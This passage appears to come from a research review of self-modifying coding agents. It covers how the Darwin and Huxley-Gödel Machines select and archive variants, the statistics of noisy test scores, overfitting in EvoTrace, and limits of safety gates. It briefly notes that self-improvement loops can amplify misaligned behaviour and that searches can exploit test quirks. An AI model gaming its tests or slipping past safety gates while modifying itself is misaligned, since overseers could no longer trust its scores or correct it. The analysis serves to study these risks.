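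Rong He then repeated the edits eight times in a row, keeping an edited version only if its score on a separate set of questions had not dropped. Two versions of this loop and an established method for improving prompts each gained 13 to 15 points on the faulty playbook by removing the rounding rule. On the sound playbook, their average changes ranged from −0.3 to +0.6 points.

An agent that wrote short programs to answer questions about a shop's database showed a similar pattern. It improved even without planted errors, because its own faults, such as comparing prices in dollars with prices in cents, each caused many failures. When the researcher restricted the edit to the faulty part, the agent's held-out score rose by 9.8 points.

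These results suggest that an edit helps most when it can fix a single fault that causes many failures. This would also explain why six of ELITE's first seven edits raised the score, since its starting agent could change a file only by overwriting it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the faulty agents also had lower scores and so had more room to improve.

### Which edits help in longer searches

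Real agent code is much longer than a playbook. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines edits to longer programs. Its dataset, EvoTrace, covers 121 searches by four systems and five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each search, a model made about 100 attempts to improve a program for a mathematical problem or a programming contest. These programs don't edit themselves, so the dataset shows how language models edit code but not how an agent's changes affect its later edits.

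A language model sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine types, and most edits belonged to more than one:

- changing numerical settings
- refining an existing routine
- replacing a core method
- adding a component
- making the code faster
- fixing a bug
- removing code
- reorganising code
- adding or removing an external library

Changes to numerical settings were the most common. The three types most strongly associated with a higher score were rarer: external libraries (104 edits, odds ratio 3.58), faster code (464 edits, odds ratio 1.61) and new core methods (1,075 edits, odds ratio 1.55). If 20% of other edits raised the score, for example, these ratios would mean success rates of about 47%, 29% and 28%.

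The figure for libraries is the least certain, because it is based on few edits and the library label was the only one that failed a check against human judgement. Edits that add a library often replace the core method too, so the library itself may not be what helps. Tuning numbers had some use, since such changes were 1.27 times as common among the ancestors of the best final programs as among all edits.

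Tuning may not need a language model for every step. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematical searches and used a standard optimisation method to adjust their numbers, with 24 tests for each program. The tuned program did at least as well as the search's final result in 13 of the 15 cases they compared.

The models also kept bringing back code they had removed. In a typical search, about 30% of the added lines restored code deleted earlier in the same line of descent, usually about five steps before. The main text describes these as exact copies, but an appendix also counts lines that differ only in their numbers and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact copies may be lower.

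The rate rose during 118 of the 121 searches. Some rise is expected, because deleted lines accumulate and give new lines more to match. Restoring a line can also make sense if removing it did harm. Even so, a model shown what earlier edits had removed might repeat fewer failed experiments.

Most attempts contributed nothing directly to the best program. It typically had only four ancestors in the contest searches and six in the mathematical ones, so more than 90 of the roughly 100 attempts were on branches that did not lead to it.

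Luck also played a part in the successes. The researchers chose 36 edits, most of which had set a new best score, and gave a model the prompt behind each one ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, but they were almost never identical to the original and typically reached about 76% of its score.

### Edits by stronger models

The Darwin Gödel Machine runs used o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the playbook studies used even weaker models. Experiments with stronger models have mostly measured whether edits help overall, not whether they target specific problems.

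Single edits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 had little effect on average in the experiment by Darzi and colleagues. Longer searches don't always do better. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three models try to improve their own agent code on 45 command-line tasks. The researchers chose the best version using ten more tasks and tested it on another 34. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. With so few tasks, the test could easily have missed a small improvement.

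*CoTrace* (2026) describes similarly small gains when leading models proposed changes to the agent code around a much smaller model. Five rounds of ten proposals each raised the number of solved tasks from 65 to 66 out of 102. With a somewhat larger model inside the agent, the number rose from 77 to 81. Repeating a test can change the result by about two tasks.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the command-line tasks left little to gain because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve. They found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must work out for itself. Some agents could change their own tools, skills and memory during a game, while others had the same number of moves but fixed agent code. Being able to make changes raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6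 Terra. The agents wrote tools that helped them explore and understand the games. Because they adapted to each game separately, the result doesn't show that the changes would help in other games.

Gains can also depend on which parts a model may change together. *HookEvo* (2026) reports an experiment on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Adding updates about the agent's inventory to its instructions raised the score by 6 points. Letting the model connect the inventory to the code that checks each action raised it by another 62 points, because the code could then stop the agent from leaving before picking up an object.

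A stronger model doesn't necessarily write better edits. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seven models revised the written guidance that agents used, such as prompts and stored procedures. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst models' revisions differed by at most 3.1 points. On one benchmark, revisions by the small model Qwen3.5-9B raised scores by 3.8 points, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 2.3. The models could not change the agents' tools, where programming skill might matter more.

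Training a model to write edits may help more than using a larger one. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter model that learned from whether its edits worked. Agents it edited scored 53.6%, while agents edited by GLM-5.2, a much larger model, scored 48.8%.

Even strong models often misjudge why an agent failed. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in agents that revised their stored lessons, skills or guidance after failures. The agents often succeeded when they retried a failed task but rarely improved on new ones. In the updates the researchers checked by hand, GPT-5.6 Sol misidentified the cause of the failure in 25–39% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 31–53%. Some updates also turned a correct observation into a bad rule. For example, "go back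 before a new search" became "always go back from a results page".

The test was deliberately hard, because the agents learned only from tasks they had repeatedly failed, and nobody told them what had gone wrong. Even when Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons they had verified, in four of five comparisons the agents did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons, though they repaired slightly more of the original failures. The lessons were too closely tied to the tasks they came from. Learning from successful attempts produced larger gains on new tasks, probably because a success shows a complete sequence of actions that works.

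## How evolutionary search keeps, reuses and discards variants

A search can improve a program even when most edits make it worse, if it can go back to an earlier version. Suppose nine edits in ten lower an agent's success rate by two points and the tenth raises it by five. An agent that keeps every edit loses 13 points over ten attempts. If a test identifies the good edit and the search discards the rest, the agent gains five points, and the only loss is the money spent on the nine failures. Selection can therefore work even if the average edit does harm, as long as edits differ widely in quality and a test can identify the best ones.

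### Three rules for choosing the next parent

After testing a child, the search has to decide which version to edit next. Suppose version A solves 20% of the test tasks, its child B solves 26%, and B's child C solves 18%. There are three common rules:

- Continue from the latest working version. The search edits C, along with whatever made it worse than B.
- Continue from the best version. The search edits B and never returns to C.
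- Keep an archive and continue from any member. The search picks A, B or C at random, with better odds for higher scores.

A search that always continues from the best version stops making progress when no single edit helps. In the earlier example of a program that stored waiting times in seconds, switching to milliseconds took two edits, and each did harm without the other. A search with an archive could keep the version with only one of the edits and add the other later. Researchers call such a version a stepping stone, meaning that it is no better than its parent but leads to a version that is.

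### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

The search that *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes uses an archive. It starts from a simple coding agent with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. On SWE-bench it made 80 attempts to produce a new version, two at a time. A typical attempt has six steps:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, including hidden tests that the parent never saw. It then writes up one general improvement in the form of a bug report about the parent's code.
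3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handles the report like any other programming task, except that the code to be edited is a copy of its own.
4. The search deletes the child if it doesn't compile or can no longer edit code.
5. The child attempts 10 tasks, which also show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140, making 200 in total.
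6. The search adds every working child to the archive, whatever its score.

The agents can change their own code but not this procedure. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that keeps the archive and also lets agents rewrite how they propose and apply changes.

In step 1, a version's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to its weight. For a version with success rate s and c working children, the weight is

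w = σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

The numerator rises with the score, and the denominator reduces the weight of versions that the search has already used.

| Success rate | No children | One child | Four children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| 40% | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.054 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.100 |

An agent with no children that scores 30% has a weight of 0.119, so the search picks it slightly more often than an agent that scores 50% and has four children, whose weight is 0.100. In the example above, B has a 40% chance of being the next parent, C has 37% and A has 23%. C is almost as likely as B despite its lower score, because B already has a child.

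The formula counts only children that can still edit code. A parent whose children all lose that ability therefore keeps its full weight, and the search may keep wasting attempts on it.

### What the archive contributed

The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench test tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. The developers also ran three variants of the system. Two changed the rule for choosing parents, and the third kept the archive but had the starting agent make every edit. The table shows the best score in each run, on SWE-bench and on 50 tasks from Polyglot.

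| Next parent | Who edits | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any version in the archive | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best version | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working version | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Any version in the archive | The first agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The run that always continued from the latest version barely improved on SWE-bench and scored 14.0% on Polyglot, the same as the starting agent. This is strong evidence that the system needed some form of selection.

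The evidence that an archive beats continuing from the best version is weaker, because there was only one SWE-bench run of each kind and luck has a large effect on such runs. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* simulated archive searches using edits with no average benefit, and most ended between 37% and 65%, a range that includes the 39.7% in the table. The Polyglot result is more convincing because three runs with the archive averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, while the one run that continued from the best version reached 30.0%.

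The variants in the comparisons also had unequal budgets, although each had the same number of attempts. The full system cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, while the latest-version and first-agent runs cost about $10,000 each.

Part of the improvement carried over to another model and another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which that search had not used, the same agent scored 28.9% and the starting agent 14.2%. But when Ren and colleagues ran the system themselves with other models and tasks, little or none of the gain carried over to other benchmarks.

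Continuing from the latest version can work if the average edit helps. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), newer models edited two lines of descent for ten generations. Each agent edited the latest version in its line, without task scores to guide it. On average, the final pair scored between one and seven points higher than the starting agent in all six combinations of benchmark and model family.

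Yang and colleagues also ran two searches that did use scores, each making ten revisions. One always revised the latest version, and the other chose parents from an archive. Both returned the version with the best score on ten development tasks. On other tasks, the latest-version search did better in three of four comparisons and the archive search in one. The differences were only one to five tasks, so neither method has a clear advantage in such short searches. An archive probably matters more in long searches where edits often do harm.

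### Two drops on the way to the best agent

Two versions in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that always continued from the best version would have abandoned both. The archive kept them, and their descendants outperformed every earlier version.

These drops may mean that the versions really were worse, and that later edits repaired the damage or built on a change that wasn't yet useful. Or the versions may have been as good as their parents and scored lower by chance. A version that truly solves 40% of tasks will often score between 34% and 46% on a 60-task test. In either case, deleting a version after one low score could have been a mistake.

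But the drops don't prove that the search needed these two versions, because nobody reran it without them. Most low-scoring versions in an archive don't lead to better ones, and each attempt to build on one leaves fewer attempts for higher-scoring versions.

An archive also allows several attempts at the same idea. Many of the system's proposals were for more precise editing tools, and different implementations led to very different scores, so a low score for one implementation is weak evidence against the idea.

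### Judging a version by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents that solve many tasks, on the assumption that a better programmer will also make better changes to itself. Wang and colleagues questioned this assumption when they introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine in October 2025. They argued that parents should be chosen for how good their descendants will become, and that a parent's own score predicts this poorly.

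They use the biological term *clade* for a version together with all its descendants. The quantity they would like to know is

CMP(a) = E[highest true success rate in the clade of a when the search ends].

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity, and E is the average over the ways the search might continue. Nobody can calculate it, because it depends on versions that don't exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests completed so far:

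estimate = tasks passed by all versions in the clade / tasks attempted by all versions in the clade.

Suppose version P passes 30 of 60 tasks and its two children pass 20 and 16. Version Q passes 24, but its children pass 30 and 33. P's own score is higher, 50% against 40%. When each version is counted together with its children, as a clade, P has 66 passes out of 180, or 37%, and Q has 87, or 48%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is therefore more likely to edit Q.

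To choose which version to edit, the search draws a random success rate for each one from the range that fits its clade's results, then picks the version with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so the search sometimes picks its version even when another has a higher estimate. Toward the end of the search, the ranges narrow and the choice depends more on the estimates.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests versions one task at a time instead of in blocks. The Darwin Gödel Machine may continue testing a child that has failed nine tasks in a row, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine can switch to a more promising version. It creates a new version whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. By this rule, 800 tests are enough for about 55 versions, whereas giving every version 60 tests would cover only 13.

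The definition of CMP concerns the best member of a clade, but the estimate is an average over all the tests, so a clade with one excellent version and many poor ones could get a low estimate. The system reduces this problem by testing promising versions more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

To check the estimates, Wang and colleagues compared them with the best score each version's descendants had reached by the end of a search. They left out the version's own tests and the branch with the best descendant, because including them would have made the clade estimate look better than it was. The correlations in the table give more weight to versions with more tests.

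| Measure used to choose parents | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| System built by Robeyns and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Without the weighting, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's correlations are 0.51 on SWE-bench, only slightly above the first system's 0.44, and 0.87 on the other benchmark. Searches of this size contain only dozens of versions, so the correlations are imprecise, but clade results were the better predictor in every comparison.

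The effect on the final agents was smaller. Starting from the same agent and with 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on SWE-bench and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%. On Polyglot they reached 30.5% and 27.1%. Both differences amount to two tasks out of about 60. The Huxley-Gödel Machine was also faster, using 517 hours of processor time on SWE-bench instead of 1,231, but part of the speedup came from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

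A longer search with 8,000 tests on all of SWE-bench Verified raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the rate rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, a difference of 11 tasks. More than half of the gain carried over to the new tasks, although they were similar to the original ones.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a search that knew the exact value of CMP could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, every change uses the same amount of resources and proofs use none. The theorem does not cover a search that only estimates CMP.

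### Learning from discarded versions

Deleting a failed child variant saves storage and prevents the search from building on it. But if the search keeps no record of the attempt, a later agent can repeat the mistake. This may help explain why the searches that Pelleriti and colleagues studied so often restored deleted code.

SelfSearch keeps the record of an edit separate from the edited code. At the start, it has the first agent make two practice edits, then deletes the edited versions and keeps only the records of how the agent made them. Later agents read the records from the previous generation. When Yang and colleagues removed access to these records, average success on SWE-bench fell by 2.1 percentage points with one model family and 2.9 with the other. These drops amount to five and seven fewer successes in 240 attempts, so they could be due to chance.

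The records of failed tasks are also useful. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines store many of them but show the editing model only one at a time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, added two kinds of edit that compare records:

- The agent compares its attempts at two different tasks, at least one of which it failed, and looks for a common weakness.
- The agent compares its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage. If the other agent succeeded, the first tries to work out what it did differently and adapt that to its own code.

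If an agent fails a task that involves searching a project, editing a file and running tests, any of the three steps could be at fault. If it also fails a task that involves only editing a file and writing documentation, editing is the most likely cause, because it is the only step the two tasks share. This reasoning works only if both failures have the same cause.

The system can compare two agents only if both have attempted the same task. When it chooses what to test next, it therefore favours tasks that some earlier version has failed. The comparisons use existing records, so they need no extra tests.

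Liu and colleagues compared their system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Both systems used the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and each had 200 tests and 24 edits. The first two rows below show results on the benchmarks that guided the searches. The other two show how the agents from the Polyglot searches did on new benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel | Mendel Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
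| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, about 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The agent leads by only three tasks on SWE-bench Verified but by nine on Polyglot, and it also did better on both new benchmarks. It is less clear that the comparisons caused the improvement. On Polyglot, the system scored 79.7% without edits based on comparing two tasks, and 74.6% without edits based on comparing two agents. Both scores are close to the 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of edit. Either the two kinds work well only in combination, or the full system had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for only a few independent runs.

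They also give a mathematical argument that comparing records makes an edit more likely to fix the right fault. The argument assumes that the comparisons narrow the list of possible causes without excluding the real one. Language models often misdiagnose failures, so this assumption will not always hold. In simulations where comparing records did not make a correct repair more likely, the system's advantage disappeared.

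### Simple alternatives to evolutionary search

An elaborate search may add little to what a language model can do with repeated attempts. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two simple alternatives. In one, a model writes many programs independently and the researchers keep the best. In the other, the model writes a batch of programs, then sees a random selection of those that ran and writes another batch. Neither method uses scores to choose which programs to build on.

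On nine mathematical problems, with $20 for each, independent attempts matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four, and the batch method did so on six. On ten programming-contest problems, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, the batch method beat AIDE, a specialised search system, in six, while independent attempts beat it in two. Some problems therefore benefit from building on earlier programs, even if selecting those programs carefully adds little.

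How people formulated a problem sometimes mattered more than which search method they used. For one mathematical problem, where lower values are better, the searches had improved the best known value only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to allow a wider range of solutions, all three methods reached 0.3482.

These programs do not edit themselves, so independent attempts lose less than they would in a self-modifying agent, where an early improvement can help with later edits. The experiment by Darzi and colleagues is a closer comparison. With GPT-4o, the best of 96 measured edits to a coding agent scored 2.3 points lower on HumanEval+ than the agent found by the Huxley-Gödel rule, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the difference was 1.4 points. These gaps suggest that the search probably helped, but only a little.

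### What a rising best score leaves out

The best score in an archive cannot fall, because the search keeps the version that achieved it. A rise in that score shows that the search has found a version that does better on the test, but not why it does better. Pelleriti and colleagues list several possible reasons: a new method, better numerical settings for an old one, a new combination of familiar ideas, or a program that exploits quirks of the test.

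Private tests of the best programs from 30 contest searches showed that two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted, meaning that their gains failed to carry over. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its rating on the private tests fell by 1,610 points. Another system's rating on the same problem rose by 1,606.

The explanation that accompanies an edit doesn't establish which change raised the score either. In the SIFT search, for example, the top-scoring version's main new feature was off by default and so could not have produced the high score. To find out which change matters, someone has to remove the changes one at a time and repeat the tests. A search can build on a version without anyone knowing why it works, but the people who run the search then have little basis for predicting whether the gain will last when the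 tasks change.

Selection also can't remove a fault that doesn't affect the score. A child inherits all of its parent's code, so one useful edit can carry an unnoticed fault into every later version. If each accepted edit has a 10% chance of adding such a fault, a version ten edits from the start has a 65% chance of containing at least one. Selection may even favour the fault, as it would have with the loose-matching editor, which outscored its parent on a test that included no requests for a missing setting.

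*Darwin Gödel Machine* warns that a self-improvement loop could amplify misaligned behaviour over generations if its benchmark doesn't measure safety. The paper reports finding no harmful behaviour in its agents, which ran in sandboxes with time limits while the developers monitored changes to the agents' code.

An archive makes such faults easier to trace. Once someone has found a fault by other means, they can search back through the line of descent for the edit that introduced it and restart from the version before that edit. But restarting discards every useful edit made since, and repairing the latest version instead adds another change that might break something.

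## What a test score says about a change

Most searches choose versions by their scores, but a score is only an estimate. Even if a test's tasks are a random sample of the work that users will give an agent, the agent's score on 60 tasks can be far from its true success rate over all of that work.

### Noise from the agent and luck with the tasks

Part of the error comes from the agent. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The rest comes from the sample, because another 60 tasks might have suited the agent better. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the agent's chance of solving task i, and p its true success rate, which is the average of p<sub>i</sub> over all tasks. If the agent attempts each of n tasks once, the two sources of error combine like this:

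variance of the score = (average of p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)) / n + (variance of p<sub>i</sub>) / n = p(1 − p) / n.

The first term is run-to-run noise, and the second is variation from which tasks happened to be chosen. The square root of their sum is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true rate. For 60 tasks and a true rate of 50%, it is √(0.25/60) = 0.065, or about 6.5 percentage points. A score of 50% is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 37% to 63%.

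Suppose an agent always solves 30% of all tasks, never solves another 30%, and solves the remaining 40% half the time. On a 60-task test, its score has a standard error of 4.1 points from run-to-run variation and 5.0 points from the choice of tasks. Averaging many runs of the same test would remove the first error but not the second, which only adding tasks can reduce. Halving the total error takes four times as many tasks.

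A developer usually wants to know whether a child is better than its parent. Testing both on the same tasks removes much of the luck, because only the tasks on which they differ affect the comparison. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired seven of 58 tasks and broke six. That is a gain of 1.7 points with a standard error of √13/58, or 6.2 points. If a child and its parent differ on 13 tasks, the child has to solve at least ten of them before luck alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

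Some gates check for tasks that the parent solved and the child fails. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes two recent systems that screen changes for such regressions. A gate that rejected a change for any single regression would reject nearly every change. In the example above, the agent solves about 12 of its unreliable tasks on any one run, and an exact copy would solve the same 12 again only once in 4,096 attempts.

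Many tests have fewer than 60 tasks. One experiment in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) used 12 tasks to develop changes, eight to validate them, and two held-out sets of 20. At a 50% success rate, a score on eight tasks has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

### The winner's curse

The version with the highest score is usually lucky as well as good. Suppose a search produces several versions that all have the same true success rate of 50%, and tests each on 60 tasks. One of them will have the best score, and that score will be too high. The average error grows with the number of versions:

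| Equally good versions | Error of the best score, in standard errors | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 12 |
| 80 | 2.4 | 16 |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The table assumes that the versions' errors are independent. If all the versions are tested on the same tasks, an easy set raises every score and doesn't affect which version wins. If the same tasks are also easy or hard for every version, only the run-to-run noise differs between them. In the earlier example that noise was 4.1 points, so the best of 80 would look about ten points better than the others.

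Real versions differ in quality, which makes the curse weaker. If their true rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation T, and each score has standard error E, the best guess for any version is

average + (score − average) × T² / (T² + E²).

If T and E are both 6.5 points and the average version scores 30%, a version that scores 50% probably has a true rate of about 40%.

Picking the highest score still makes sense, but treating that score as exact in later decisions causes problems. A gate that requires a child to beat its parent's recorded score will reject real improvements if luck raised the parent's score. Retesting the parent alongside the child avoids this.

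### The gap on Polyglot

The Darwin Gödel Machine's search on Polyglot chose an agent that scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection. That agent then scored 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225 tasks, which includes those 50. The starting agent scored 14.0% on the 50 tasks and 14.2% on the full benchmark, so the 50 tasks weren't unusually easy for it.

Noise alone could explain the 7.3-point gap. If the agent's true rate was 30.7%, its score on 50 tasks had a standard error of 6.5 points, and an agent picked in advance would score at least 7.3 points too high only about one time in eight. Picking the highest scorer makes such a gap unsurprising, because the best score among just five equally good versions would be about 7.6 points too high on average. The search made 80 attempts, although fewer versions probably took the 50-task test, because each first had to solve more than 40% of a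 ten-task test. The gap could also come from edits that suited those particular 50 tasks, and the two scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The score rose by 16.5 points on the full benchmark, about a third less than the apparent gain of 24 points. This smaller gain is still more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Repeating the whole search doesn't reveal this kind of error. The three Polyglot searches had similar best scores, but each was the highest of many in its search, so all three were probably too high. The best of many scores also varies less than a single score. With 80 equally good versions tested on 50 tasks, the best score would vary by only about three points from one search to the next.

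The gain also depended on the language model. During the search, the agents were tested with o3-mini. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, the final agent scored 33.3% on the full benchmark and the starting agent 32.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 36.8% and 35.6%. *Darwin Gödel Machine* presents these results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but differences of about three tasks in 225 are well within what chance could produce.

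### Using the same test repeatedly

The winner's curse would occur even if someone had written every version before the first test. A search can inflate scores further, because it uses earlier scores to decide what to write next. Imagine a program that answers 60 yes-or-no questions from a table of random answers. It receives only its score, not the correct answers. It changes one answer at a time and keeps the change if the score rises. After trying 60 changes it scores 100%, but it would still get only about half of any new questions right.

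Because of this, a test that guides a search has to be much larger. Suppose developers want to be 95% sure that all the scores are within five points of the true rates. A standard calculation shows that

n = ln(40k) / (2 × 0.05²)

tasks are enough for k versions. For 80 versions written in advance, that is about 1,600 tasks. If each version depends on earlier results, the guarantee has to cover every version that the search might have written. With a single yes-or-no answer after each of 80 tests, there are about 2<sup>80</sup> such versions, and n rises to about 12,000. A search limited to ten tests would need about 2,100. These are worst-case figures, and most searches overfit far less than the lookup table does. But real searches also learn more from each test than one yes or no. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the model that proposes changes reads the hidden tests for a failed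 task, although the developers checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of memorised answers.

One remedy is to reveal less about test results. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard for machine-learning contests that reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so contestants learn very little from failed attempts.

A held-out test works only while its tasks play no part in choosing changes. The system in *Self-Harness* (2026) accepts a change only if performance holds up on both the tasks used to develop it and a "held-out" set. The second check makes the system less likely to accept a change that scored well by luck. But once the system has used the second set to choose several changes, the score on that set is no longer an independent measurement, and a final test needs a third set.

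A gate can also use a margin and accept a child only if the gain is too large to be luck. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, combine a margin with a limit on how flexible the system may become. Their example is a learner that separates two kinds of point with a polynomial curve and may raise the curve's degree whenever that improves its results. With ten training points, a polynomial of degree nine can reproduce any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the learner has learned anything. They prove that learning from limited data stays reliable for every possible source of data only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of everything the system could become. The margin works only if the validation data are independent of the search, so reusing one test set undermines this guarantee too.

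### Public and private scores in EvoTrace

Programming contests are a good check on overfitting because they keep the tests that decide the final ranking private. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the starting program with the one that had the best public score in each of 30 searches from their EvoTrace dataset. They ran both programs on the private tests of the contest site AtCoder and converted the results into the site's rating points.

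| Search system | Searches | Private rating rose | No change | Private rating fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

A better public score was accompanied by a better private rating in only nine of the 30 searches, and by a worse one in another nine. By these counts, three of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, although the paper's text says two.

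The size of the changes matters as much as their direction. Six of the nine falls were 69 points or less, including one of a single point, so some may be noise. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. The largest gains were of similar size, up to 2,194 points. On one problem, three of the four systems ended with a worse private rating. Pelleriti and colleagues found that which problem a system worked on predicted overfitting better than which system it was.

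### Showing that a harm is rare

A success rate of 50% is easy to estimate roughly. It is much harder to show that something almost never happens, such as an agent deleting a user's files. If a version does harm in a fraction h of its runs, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is

(1 − h)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−hn</sup>.

If each run has a small, independent chance h of causing harm, the chance that n runs are all harmless is about e^(−hn). The 95% upper limit on h after n harmless runs is the value that makes this chance 5%. At that value, hn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0, so the limit is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

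A clean test of 60 tasks therefore can't rule out harm in as many as one run in 20. Showing that the rate of harm is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs if one of them fails. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper puts the cost of 60 tasks at about $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot. At those prices, 30,000 runs would cost $175,000 on SWE-bench or $2,500 on Polyglot for each version.

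Even then, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100 harmful runs for every million that users start. The calculation also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble real use, so running the same 60 tasks 500 times is not enough.

Self-modification adds a further difficulty because the 30,000 clean runs are evidence about the version that produced them. We can't be certain that they apply to the edited version unless someone can show that the edit doesn't affect the relevant behaviour. A developer whose program changes every day may never collect enough runs of any one version.

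### Errors that add up

Suppose each change that a gate accepts has a 5% chance of being bad. After 20 accepted changes, the chance that all are good is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, so the chance of at least one bad change is 64%. After 50 changes, that chance rises to 92%. Keeping the total risk over 20 changes below 5% requires a risk of about 0.25% per change.

Testing each change at the usual 5% significance level does not achieve even the first of these figures. At that level, 5% of useless changes pass, but the share of passing changes that are useless can be far higher when few proposals help, as with forecasts.

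Small losses can also accumulate. A gate that accepts any child no more than one point worse than its parent could let an agent lose 20 points in 20 steps. In 2021 Jean Feng and colleagues studied this problem in software that supports medical decisions, where it is called bio-creep. Comparing each child with a fixed early version, as well as with its parent, would limit the decline.

### A proposed limit on safety gates

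Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can accept improvements forever while keeping the total risk finite. At step n, let δ<sub>n</sub> be the chance that the gate accepts a change if it is unsafe, and t<sub>n</sub> the chance that it accepts a change if it is safe. The gate should meet two conditions:

- The sum of all δ<sub>n</sub> is finite, so that the gate has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change.
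- The sum of all t<sub>n</sub> is infinite, so that the gate never in effect stops accepting safe ones.

The gate sees only some measured features of each change, and safe and unsafe changes can look alike. To let fewer unsafe changes through, it must be stricter, and then it also turns away more safe ones. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve for both kinds, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average. The best possible gate then has these acceptance rates:

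| Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% |

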